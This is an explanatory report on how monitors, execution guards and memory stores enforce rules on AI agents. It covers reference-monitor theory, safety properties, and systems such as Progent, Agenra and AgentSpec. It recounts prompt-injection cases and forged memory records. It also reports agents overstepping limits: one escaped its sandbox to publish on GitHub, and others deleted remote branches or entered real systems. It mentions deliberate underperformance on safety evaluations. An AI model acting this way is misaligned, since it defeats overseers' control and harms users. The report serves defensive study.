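# What monitors, execution guards and memory stores can each enforce in AI agent systems

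## The three components and what it means to enforce a rule

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, reads that text, carries out the operations it requests (sending an email, running a command, moving money) and returns the results so the model can choose its next step. An agent with access to a mailbox or a bank account needs rules about whom it may write to, how much it may spend and when it must stop.

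Three components around the model affect whether such rules hold. A monitor observes the agent's behaviour and reports on it. An execution guard (or guard) decides whether a proposed operation runs. A memory store keeps information outside the model, which may include the rules themselves, and returns it to the model later. One product can contain all three, but each does something different when the model proposes an action that a rule forbids.

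### One turn of an agent

A small example makes the parts easier to place. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, follows an assistant that handles a user's email and payments with two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`, under three rules:

- P1: the assistant never emails a body containing personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- P2: the assistant's transfers to any one recipient never add up to more than a cap $c$ in a day, where a trusted clock supplies the day.
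- P3: after the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing further.

Suppose the user asks this assistant to pay a builder's 400-euro invoice and confirm by email. Except for the last step, the sequence below follows the loop that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see at this step. In Codex this is a list of items, each with a role that sets its priority (system first, then developer, user and assistant), together with definitions of the available tools. The user's request goes in here, and so does anything the harness retrieves from a memory store.
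2. The model produces either a final reply or a tool call, a structured request such as `transfer(builder, 400)`. At this point no money has moved. The tool call is still only text.
3. The harness runs the tool call, and the money moves.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The model may now propose the email. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.
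5. If the agent has a memory store, the harness may save something for later tasks, such as the builder's account number.

The guard runs between the second and third steps, where it receives the tool call and returns a decision before the harness runs anything. A monitor can read any available text, including the context, the proposed tool calls, the results and, after the run, the logs. The memory store supplies text when the harness assembles the context and saves new text when the work is over.

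Memory matters because the model retains nothing between queries. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, which Bolin attributes mainly to keeping each request self-contained and supporting customers who do not want their data stored. A rule the user stated an hour ago can affect the next proposal only if the harness puts it back into the context, either word for word or in whatever form remains after the harness compacts a long conversation.

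### Influence, detection and prevention

A component can influence what the model proposes, detect what the agent did, or prevent an operation from running, regardless of what the model proposes. A component with one of these powers does not necessarily have the others.

Text in the context can influence what a model does, but it can't block a tool call. Writing P3 into the assistant's instructions presumably makes the model more likely, perhaps much more likely, to stop emailing after a revocation, but the model may still produce a `send_email` call. Codex, for example, includes a message in its prompt that describes the sandbox, meaning the limits on which files and network connections a command can use. The sandbox itself is separate code, and Bolin notes that it covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds from outside servers have to supply their own protection.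 So Codex enforces the list of writable folders when the model calls the shell, but when the model calls an added tool, Codex itself provides only the list in the prompt.

A memory store also works by influencing the model. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) opens with a file-management assistant whose persistent memory holds a genuine instruction to preserve files. If a second record claims the authority to cancel that instruction, the model cannot verify the claim from the text in memory. The paper proposes a check outside the model. In tests, the check rejected all 750 forged, tampered, replayed and unsigned records, and no files outside the permitted scope were deleted in 1,350 sandbox trials. Because the checks are deterministic, these counts confirm that the code works as designed but don't estimate how well it would resist unfamiliar attacks. In 31 of 42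 further trials, the setup still led to the deletion of files inside the permitted scope. According to the paper, the remaining gap is instructions that arrive through properly authenticated channels but that the agent arguably should not follow.

Detection is the ability to read the record and recognise a violation. It lets someone warn the people affected, cut the agent off before its next step or repair the rule. For an email, it comes too late, because an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible the moment it leaves, according to *Kairos* (2026), which describes a system that holds an agent's effects back for checking. That system keeps changes to stored data in a staging area and validates them before they become final, so a verdict can come well after a change is proposed and still come before it takes effect. Whether a violation can be prevented or only detected therefore depends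 on when the effect becomes real, which differs from one kind of action to another.

The aim of prevention is to block calls that violate the installed policy "even when the agent deliberately proposes them", as Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) put it in their paper on *Agenra*, a language for writing agents' permissions. In their main example, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. The application installs the rules before the agent starts. If the model then proposes to send the raw report, write to a different address, or send a second time, the call never reaches the mail tool, whether the model was confused or an attacker had hidden instructions in a document that the agent read.

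In this report, a component enforces a rule if it prevents any operation that breaks the rule from running, even when the model proposes one. This definition is deliberately strict, and it does not rank components by usefulness. An instruction that cut violations from one in ten to one in ten thousand could easily do more good than a guard that covers half of an agent's tools, but it would not enforce the rule, because some violations would still happen.

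A guard that refuses every call satisfies this definition trivially, so the literature on enforcement adds a second requirement. Soundness requires the mechanism to stop every execution that breaks the rule, and transparency requires it to leave compliant executions alone. A guard also enforces the policy that someone wrote down, which may fall short of what the user meant. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an original version of their report policy that required the email body to carry the label "Public" but did not require it to come from the report. Under that policy the agent could send Alice unrelated public text, and the checker correctly let it through because no installed rule forbade it.

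### Two meanings of "monitor"

In computer security, a monitor is usually a component that can block actions. Ray describes runtime guardrails as monitors that inspect a proposed action and block it, rewrite it or refer it to someone else before it executes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this idea by defining a monitor as a triple $(\mu_0, \mathit{mdecide}, \mathit{mnext})$. Here $\mu_0$ is the starting state, $\mathit{mdecide}$ takes the current state and a proposed tool call and returns a response and a new state, and $\mathit{mnext}$ updates the state after each step of the agent. For example, the update might withdraw a tool after the agent reads untrusted text. This report calls such a triple a guard.

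Elsewhere, "monitor" suggests a program that reads transcripts and flags the suspicious ones. This report uses the word in that sense from here on, so a monitor observes and reports. If its verdict can stop an operation before it runs, it is acting as a guard, and the conditions for guards apply to it. The same classifier can be a monitor in one product and part of a guard in another, depending on whether the harness waits for its verdict before running the operation.

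### What a guard must satisfy

The classical conditions for enforcing a rule come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study addressed the threat of a malicious user who had legitimate access to the machine and could write and run programs on it. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. (Computer security texts still use that name for what this report calls a guard.) The mechanism had to meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And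 it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds to believe that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the requirements to a computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a sort of reference monitor. But a program had to call on the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. If the operating system itself is counted as the mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

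In an agent, the model's proposals take the place of the malicious user's program. The comparison holds even if the model isn't hostile, because text from strangers can steer what it proposes. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the three requirements almost word for word to ARM, a proxy between a model and its tools. To meet the "always invoked" requirement, every tool call passes through the proxy's evaluation function. This assumes that the model has no other path to its tools, which someone has to ensure for each installation. The proxy runs in a separate process from the model, and the agent cannot modify the proxy's rules. Its checks form four deterministic layers, which a developer can test one at a time, and a denial from any layer blocks the call.

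Tamper-proofing also comes in degrees. In Agenra, functions with machine-checked proofs make the decisions, which is about as far as anyone has taken the demand for analysis. But Shivakumar and colleagues list many things their guarantees assume without proof, including the correctness of the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the verified core. The boundary between the agent and the checker holds for an agent that only proposes calls, but it does not isolate arbitrary Python code running in the same process.

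### Which rules an execution monitor can enforce

Even a mechanism that meets all of Anderson's conditions cannot enforce every rule. The standard result on this comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which considered mechanisms that watch the steps of a running system and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider called this class EM, for execution monitoring, and it includes reference monitors and firewalls. He then asked what a rule must look like for such a mechanism to enforce it.

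The argument starts from what the mechanism has available. It has the one execution in front of it and no information about other executions that might have happened, so the rule must be one that judges each execution by itself. Nor does it have information about the future. The system might halt at any moment, so if the steps so far are unacceptable, the mechanism has to reject them now, even where a later step would have put things right. Finally, any rejection has to come after some finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. Write $\Gamma$ for the set of executions that a rule permits, $\sigma$ for an execution and $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps. The rule is a safety property if

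$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma .$$

In words, every execution that breaks the rule reaches a point after which no continuation $\tau$ could rescue it.

Access control passes this test because a forbidden access is already a violation when the program attempts it. A guarantee that every customer who pays will receive the service fails, because the service might still arrive no matter how long the customer has waited. Restrictions on information flow fail for a different reason. Whether one value leaks into another depends on what the second value would have been in other executions, and a single execution does not contain that information. P1 avoids this problem because, as Ray words the rule, it concerns what an email contains. A rule that an unapproved recipient must learn nothing about the user's personal data would restrict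 information flow, and a guard could only approximate it with a stricter rule.

P2 and P3 are also safety properties. Schneider draws an automaton with the same structure as P3 for the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The program starts in the state "no file read", where sending is allowed. Reading a file moves it to a second state, which has no transition for sending. Replacing the file read with "the user revokes access" gives P3.

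Schneider's mechanism terminates the offending program, whereas a guard around an agent usually refuses only the offending call and lets the loop continue. This difference matters little in theory, because Schneider found that letting mechanisms notify the program instead of stopping it would not change which rules are enforceable. In practice, the model has to receive the refusal, as *Kairos* explicitly requires. Otherwise, the agent continues as though the email had been sent.

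### Actions that a guard can only observe

Schneider showed that every property an execution monitor can enforce is a safety property, but that execution monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. His example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This rule is a safety property because a violation is visible at a definite moment. An execution monitor cannot enforce the rule because no mechanism can stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

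*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) turned this observation into a general theory by distinguishing controllable actions, which a mechanism can prevent, from those that are only observable, which it can register but not stop. Clock ticks are only observable, and for most mechanisms so are administrative changes such as granting someone a permission. Under this theory, a rule is enforceable only if every violation becomes irreparable at a controllable action.

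Under this theory, some rules that mention time are enforceable. Basin and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The mechanism cannot prevent the failure or control the clock, but it can observe both and refuse logins until the time has passed. They contrast this with a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of every request. The mechanism cannot enforce that rule, because the violation occurs when the clock ticks past the deadline without a delivery, and the mechanism can only observe it.

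Ray's rules are enforceable by this test. The step that breaks P3 is a send, and the step that breaks P2 is a transfer. A guard can block both if it is in their path and has been notified of the user's revocation or the new day. It can only observe the revocation itself and midnight, when the daily cap in P2 resets.

### The facts each rule needs

The three rules differ on that proviso. A guard receives the tool call, but the call alone is not enough for any of them.

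| Rule | Facts in the tool call | Facts from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | the recipient and the body | the approved list; a verdict on whether the body contains personal data |
| P2 | the recipient and the amount | the cap; the total already sent to that recipient that day; the date |
| P3 | that the call sends something | whether the user has revoked access |

For P1, looking up the recipient is an exact operation. Whether a message body contains personal data depends on its meaning, and Ray assigns that decision to a judge, which is a model or classifier that can be wrong. For example, a builder's name and mobile number at the foot of an invoice might or might not count as personal data, and checking them against a list can't decide which.

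Enforcing P2 requires a history but no such judgement. With a cap of 500 euros, three transfers of 200 to the same builder are each below the cap, but the third brings the total to 600. Ray writes the test as $\mathit{spent}_{k,w} + v \le c$, where $k$ is the recipient, $w$ the day and $v$ the amount of the new transfer. The day has to come from a trusted clock, since an agent that supplied its own date could count today's transfer against tomorrow's cap. Someone must also decide what counts as spent. Agenra deducts from a quota before the tool runs and restores nothing if the tool then fails, because the outcome of a failed attempt may be unknown. Under the same rule, a transfer that bounced would still count towards the builder's cap for the day.

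Enforcing P3 takes the least information, a single yes or no, but it also requires an agreed definition of sending. Schneider warned that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule against sending covers only those its author identified. For example, an assistant that can create calendar invitations can use one to send text to a stranger without sending an email. The yes or no must also reach the guard in time. If the user revokes access at 14:00 and the guard receives the update at 14:02, an email sent at 14:01 violates P3 even though the guard worked as designed.

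## The case for guards that decide before an action runs

People who rely on guards assume that the model will sooner or later propose a call that the rules forbid, through its own error or because someone planted instructions in a document it read. They therefore consider the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the wrong place for a limit. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, argues in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that a system prompt can describe a boundary but cannot enforce one. His team builds guards, so he has an interest in the claim, but he gives a concrete example. During a controlled cybersecurity test, a configuration error gave an agent internet access, and it entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. According to Assaraf, the test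 lacked network isolation, a list of permitted targets, narrow credentials and an independent check before execution.

Security specialists at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, take the same position in guidance from 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes them as writing, "The model is never the control." They argue that an agent acting for a person should not be able to retrieve a record that the person cannot open through the company's normal application. For actions, the pattern they consider most critical is default-deny at the tool call, so a call runs only if some rule permits it.

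A default-deny guard blocks every call that no rule permits, which makes omissions from the rules less dangerous. If the author of the rules forgets to permit a useful call, a task fails, and users tend to report it. When a guard instead allows every call that no rule forbids, the author has to foresee each harmful one, and an oversight may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Under default-deny, the author can still make a dangerous mistake by writing a permission that is too broad.

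### From a proposed call to a verdict

Suppose the assistant from the previous section is paying the builder's 400-euro invoice, which contains hidden text that names a stranger's account. The model proposes a transfer to the stranger. A guard would handle the proposal roughly as follows.

1. **The harness passes the call to the guard.** The guard receives a tool name and typed arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a system that restricts agents' tool calls, chose this point because all of an agent's external effects go through tool calls, and because code can compare names and arguments exactly, which it can't do with the model's reasoning.
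2. **The guard resolves the arguments.** It has to check the values that the tool will really receive. In Agenra, the permission language introduced earlier, the model refers to stored results by handles, and trusted code looks up the contents. The model therefore can't submit a private report while claiming that it is the public summary. In the invoice example, this step replaces a label such as "builder" with an account number.
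3. **The guard looks up identity and policy.** It needs to know whom the agent is acting for and what that person may do. Agenra keeps one permission list for the user and another for the application, and both must cover the call. If the user permits two emails and the application permits one, the guard refuses the second.
4. **The guard reaches a verdict.** Progent tries the rules that forbid a call before the rules that allow it, and blocks the call if none matches. The stranger's account matches no permission, so the transfer stops here. Other verdicts are possible. A guard may substitute a different action, for example saving an email as a draft instead of sending it, or it may ask a person.
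5. **The harness acts on the verdict.** If the guard allows the call, the harness runs it with credentials that the model never holds. If the guard blocks the call, Progent's default is to return an error that gives the reason and asks the agent to try other tools or arguments. A policy can also end the run at that point.

Keeping credentials out of the agent's context makes the guard hard to avoid. An agent that has the bank password could try to log in without going through the guard. A later section covers whether such routes exist.

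Of the verdicts a guard can return, asking a person takes the most time. Under the AWS and SANS guidance, high-impact actions go to a person however confident the system is. But Assaraf told Help Net Security that requiring approval for every action on a live system made agents nearly useless during incidents, because someone had to approve even routine reads. He now sorts actions by what they can change. Reads within an approved scope run automatically, reversible changes get tighter checks, and irreversible ones need approval.

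*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime built around this separation between what the model proposes and what the host program authorises, but states that the runtime provides no formal safety guarantee. Such a guarantee would need a precise account of which rules a guard can enforce.

### What a guard can enforce when its facts are right

Ray describes when a guard can enforce a rule without disturbing a compliant agent, assuming that every fact the guard looks up is true. This assumption is generous, because a fact such as "this email contains personal data" comes in practice from a judge that makes errors. Under this assumption, a guard can enforce a rule in this way if and only if two conditions hold. The rule must be a safety property, meaning that every violation becomes visible at some definite step, and the guard's own records must contain enough information to tell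 an acceptable history from an unacceptable one.

To state this formally, let $P$ be the set of infinite sequences of effects that a rule permits. Let $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ be the set of finite histories that can still continue into a sequence in $P$. Let $\Pi$ be the facts available to the guard. The guard itself is a machine with a finite number of control states, a few registers for values such as a user's name, and counters that it can keep separately for each recipient or day. It tests those values with a fixed set of comparisons $\mathcal{T}$. Write $\mathsf{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ for the rules whose good histories such a machine can recognise. Ray's Theorem 1 holds that, for any nonempty $P$,

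$$P \text{ is enforceable} \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \text{ is recognisable in } \mathsf{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi].$$

"Enforceable" here requires both soundness (no violation gets through) and transparency (no compliant run is disturbed). The theorem excludes the empty policy because that policy permits no behaviour, so blocking would not be a safe default under it.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the guard. The guard runs the recogniser alongside the agent. For each proposed action, it computes the state the recogniser would enter and refuses the action if that state is bad. A refused action has no outside effect, so the recogniser stays in its current state. The history of real effects therefore always stays good, and the guard never refuses an action from a compliant agent.

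Conversely, a guard can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite sequence $x$ breaks the rule even though every finite prefix of $x$ is also the start of a compliant run. Suppose an agent proposes $x$ one action at a time. At each step, the history so far, including the proposed action, matches the start of some compliant run, and transparency requires the guard to allow the action in that run. The guard has the same information in both cases, so it must allow the action here too. It therefore allows all of $x$, which breaks the rule. Ray shows that this argument also applies to guards that decide partly at random. The second condition follows because a guard that enforces the rule already separates good histories from bad ones, and so is a recogniser.

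P2, the daily cap on transfers to one recipient, satisfies both conditions. Take a cap of 500 euros and four proposed transfers to the builder on one day:

| Already sent | Proposed | Total if allowed | Verdict | Sent afterwards |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | allow | 200 |
| 200 | 250 | 450 | allow | 450 |
| 450 | 100 | 550 | block | 450 |
| 450 | 50 | 500 | allow | 500 |

In the last row, the guard allows the transfer because it counts only transfers that went through. The blocked 100 euros leaves the total at 450, and the final 50 euros exactly reaches the cap. A guard that counted proposals would reach 600 and wrongly refuse the last transfer. Splitting the blocked payment into two transfers of 50 euros would not get an agent around the cap, since the first would bring the total to 500 and the second would exceed the cap. The guard needs a counter for each recipient and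 day. Ray notes that registers alone cannot count, so a guard that could only remember and compare values would fail the theorem's second condition for P2.

The guard handles transfers in the order they arrive. If the 100-euro payment was the urgent one, the guard had no basis for reserving money for it.

Checking a policy in advance can be harder than enforcing it. A set of rules that can never block anything is probably a mistake, so a policy author would want a tool that warns about it. Ray proves that no program can do this for every policy if the policy language allows two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Any program for a simple kind of computer can then be written as a policy that is violated exactly when the program halts, so the tool would have to solve the halting problem. A guard could still enforce such a policy step by step. If counters only go up, and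 each test compares one counter with a fixed number, a program can check the policy in advance using memory polynomial in the policy's length (the class PSPACE), although it may take a long time. This works because all totals above the fixed number can be treated alike and one recipient can stand for all the others. P2, P3 and ordinary rate limits belong to this simpler class, but a cap that refunds failed transfers does not, because its counter has to go down.

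### Duties, confirmations and missing rules

A guard that decides before an action runs can only act on what the agent proposes. If a rule requires the assistant to email the builder when a payment will be late, and the model never proposes that email, the guard has no action to check.

Ray's Proposition 1 makes the limit precise using the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The guard must decide on the first payment before it knows whether a confirmation will come. Blocking the payment interferes with any agent that would have confirmed it. If the guard allows the payment and no confirmation ever follows, the agent has broken the rule, but the guard could not have identified a violation at any step. Replacing the payment doesn't help, because the replacement is either a different action or the same irreversible payment.

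Edit automata, a theoretical mechanism that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described in 2005, can enforce this rule because they can suppress an action and insert it later. An edit automaton would hold the payment and release it only when the agent proposes the confirmation. This requires a payment that can wait, and holding effects back has complications that a later section discusses.

An ordinary guard can come close to enforcing this duty with a stricter rule, such as refusing any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. That rule is a safety property and leaves at most one payment unconfirmed, but it also blocks agents that would have paid twice and then confirmed both. Alternatively, the harness can perform the duty itself. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language in which an event, such as the agent finishing its task, can trigger a predefined action. A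 developer could use this to send the confirmation automatically. The duty then depends on ordinary code and on the run reaching the triggering event, which a crash could prevent.

Missing rules are a more common problem, and no theorem about enforcement removes it. In the Agenra example from the previous section, an early policy let the agent send Alice unrelated public text. Shivakumar and colleagues fixed this by requiring the email body to come from the tool that extracts the report's public fields. But the guard would still let the agent run that tool on text supplied by an attacker and send the result, so they added another rule restricting the tool's input. They concede that the guard "cannot enforce the missing rule".

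Some harms also consist entirely of permitted actions. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade a shopping agent to favour the attacker's product among several valid options. The user authorised a purchase, so the call looks legitimate. Their guard also does not check the text the agent writes to its user, which can mislead without any tool call.

### Deciding from names and arguments

Existing designs differ mainly in the information they use to reach a verdict. Progent uses the least. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example that a Slack message may go only to the user `alice`. But each task needs different permissions, and some become clear only partway through. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed.

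At first the policy permits only a search for that email. The agent finds that the list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so it needs permission to read mail and send Slack messages. One of the emails it then reads contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Both the legitimate request for more permissions and the malicious one reached the agent as text returned by a tool.

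Progent has a language model draft the policy and propose updates, and then checks each update with a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the solver tests whether the new policy $P'$ satisfies

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

An update that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds a permission needs approval, so the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. Even if a hidden instruction fools the model that drafts the policy into requesting permission to send email, the request counts as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

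On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these main experiments, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every policy expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The results therefore mostly show how well GPT-4o, which drafted the policies, guessed which calls each task needed, rather than how much protection human approval adds. GPT-4o's initial policy, without updates, cut the share of successful AgentDojo attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to read, but a reviewer who approved requests out of habit would provide protection closer to that of automatic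 approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and because a malicious tool result may cause an update to relax them. The solver check in the May 2026 revision of Progent addresses the second problem as long as the approver is attentive, but it doesn't address the first. The failures on ASB mostly involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones, so the policy GPT-4o drafted permitted them. Hand-written rules that drew on additional human knowledge reduced these failures to zero. Automatic narrowing also lets an attacker stop a task without anyone's approval by getting the drafting model to remove a needed permission.

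AgentSpec also uses explicit rules, but it allows actions by default and intervenes only when a rule's condition holds. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. This rule would pause a transfer to a new colleague called Bob, but not one to the user's son, also called Bob.

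Because of that default, AgentSpec's safety depends on how complete its rules are. Wang and colleagues report that it prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions in their tests of household robots, adding milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robots, 95.56% of the cases they flagged were risky, but they caught only 70.96% of the risky cases. Under AgentSpec's default, the other 29% of risky cases would run. Under default-deny, an equally incomplete list of permissions would have blocked useful actions instead.

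One of AgentSpec's responses uses a language model to assess the situation and choose the next action. This may well help, but it does not enforce a rule in this report's sense, because a model still makes the decision.

### Deciding from where the data came from

Some rules can't be enforced from a tool call's name and arguments alone. Two emails to Alice may have identical text even though one was produced from the report's public fields and the other was copied from an attacker's document. A guard that checks only the recipient and the body has to treat them alike.

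CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, tracks the flow of data. According to Shi and colleagues, it works out the sequence of operations from the user's trusted request, so text the agent reads later cannot change that sequence. Each value carries capabilities, which policies use to control, among other things, who may receive that value. Shi and colleagues also say that CaMeL makes the agent somewhat less useful and requires developers to change its internal architecture, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools. Progent is their own system and CaMeL is a rival, but the architectural difference follows from the designs.

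Agenra also tracks data by labeling each value with its sensitivity, a set of categories such as "credentials", and whether its source is trusted. When an operation combines two values, the result takes the higher sensitivity and the categories of both, and it counts as trusted only if both values did. An email that quotes one line of a confidential report is therefore confidential, even if the rest of its text is public. Only designated tools may lower the sensitivity. The guard relies on those tools to remove the secrets they are supposed to remove, and on a complete record of which values went into each result.

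Shivakumar and colleagues compared Agenra with CaMeL's policy engine, without CaMeL's planner or interpreter, by implementing the same report-delivery rules on both. Both gave the required verdict in all 384 simulated task histories and in 32 further cases with stored data, so for this task at least, the two designs could enforce the same rules. The code connecting CaMeL to the task needed 13 branches and nine mutable fields to track recipients, quotas and approvals. Agenra's needed three branches and one field, plus 37 lines of declarations. Agenra's advantage was that it expressed more of the policy in a form that other software could analyse.

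### What a verified core adds

Analysis of this kind matters because harmless-looking edits to a policy can block legitimate tasks and allow forbidden ones. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and Agenra searches the permissions in that order. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer delete B. It can, however, delete A a second time, which the original policy didn't allow.

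A better rule for choosing which permission to use would not solve this in general. For example, one single-use permission might cover A or B, and another A or C. If the first request is for A, the guard must use one of them without knowing what comes next. If it uses the first, a later request for B fails, and if it uses the second, a later request for C fails.

Agenra therefore checks each revision before anyone installs it. Of 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that kept every declared workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote these revisions themselves, so the result does not show how often real edits would pass. The certificate covers only legitimate workflows. For example, raising the email limit from one to two keeps every workflow intact but allows a second email, which the original task forbade.

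The proofs made less difference in trials with live agents. Shivakumar and colleagues compared an earlier, verified Agenra policy with a simple guard they wrote by hand and with no guard at all. Fixed attacks led an unguarded Qwen model to send the private report without authorisation in 15 of 20 runs, and a Hermes model in one of 20. Either guard reduced both figures to zero. The attacks still disrupted the work. Qwen completed the task in only five of the 20 runs and Hermes in ten, with or without a guard. When the researchers later replayed calls captured in the trials, the Agenra policy admitted five emails whose text came from the wrong source, and the hand-written guard admitted none. The earlier policy had no rule about where the text had to come from, and a proof that the checker applies its rules correctly cannot make up for a missing rule.

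Trials with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, showed no security benefit from either guard on tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub, because no attack succeeded even without a guard. This is weak evidence against guards, since each configuration faced only 18 attacks and Haiku did not reach the malicious text in six of them. A trial also cannot measure how a guard would handle a forbidden call if the model never proposes one.

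## The case for monitors that judge behaviour

A guard can count euros and compare account numbers exactly, but many rules, like P1's ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, depend on meaning. A rule such as "do only what the user asked" is even harder to enforce, because the same command can be authorised in one conversation and unauthorised in the next. People who rely on monitors conclude that something has to read and judge what the agent is doing, including behaviour that the rule writers did not foresee.

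*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's internal incident log for its coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which might have belonged to a colleague. A guard could forbid all such deletions, but it would also block the ones users had plainly asked for.

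The other reason to judge behaviour is that models can act in ways their developers did not foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told it to post some results only to Slack, but after an hour the model found a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions requested. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, and OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour. In other sessions, each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI concluded that a safety system must consider the outcome a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed.

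### What a monitor can read

A log of tool calls records what the agent tried to do, but it leaves out the agent's reasons and often where a call's arguments came from. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks actions in place of the user, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and it removes tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. But if the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found it in a query or made it up.

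Operating systems, networks and identity services keep separate records of the files a process opened, the connections it made and the account it used. These records can reveal what a script did after the agent started it, but they don't contain the user's request. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* describes a Microsoft system that combines such signals with the agent's own activity to estimate whether the agent is drifting from its task. (Some of these sensors can also block operations, which a later section covers.)

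A monitor can also read a whole session, as OpenAI's now does for its long-running models. This exposes plans that no single step reveals, but the monitor still doesn't see what the agent did in other sessions.

The most distinctive record is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three monitors. One reads the inputs and the chain of thought, another reads the inputs, actions and results, and a full-context monitor reads all of these. According to OpenAI, highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without reading the chain of thought. Subtler misbehaviour can be harder to identify from actions alone. If a model deliberately does poor work on a safety evaluation, its actions may look exactly like those of a model that lacks the ability, and only the reasoning might separate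 the two, provided the model writes it down.

### What follows from an alert

An alert changes nothing until a person or program acts on it. The mildest response is to warn the agent. Anthropic runs a separate probe over tool results, and when text looks like planted instructions, the harness adds a warning before the agent reads that text, though the agent may still follow the instructions.

OpenAI's session monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who resumes the work if the alarm was false. The pause prevents only actions the agent has not yet taken. For Astra's internal use, an alert pages staff who can stop the workload. eWeek reports in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

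Microsoft's system can restrict an agent in stages. If an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and then attempts something unrelated, the system can withdraw the agent's permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. If the estimated risk keeps rising, the system can isolate the agent or stop it.

Claude Code's harness waits for the classifier's verdict before running an action, so the classifier acts as a guard in this report's terms. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of working around the refusal. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in one session, the harness brings in a person, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface.

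### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Suppose the email assistant proposes 10,000 emails, of which 10 would violate P1. A judge with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1% catches nine of the 10 violations. It also blocks about 100 of the 9,990 permitted emails, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. Most of the alarms are false because permitted emails vastly outnumber violations, even though the judge blocks only 1% of them.

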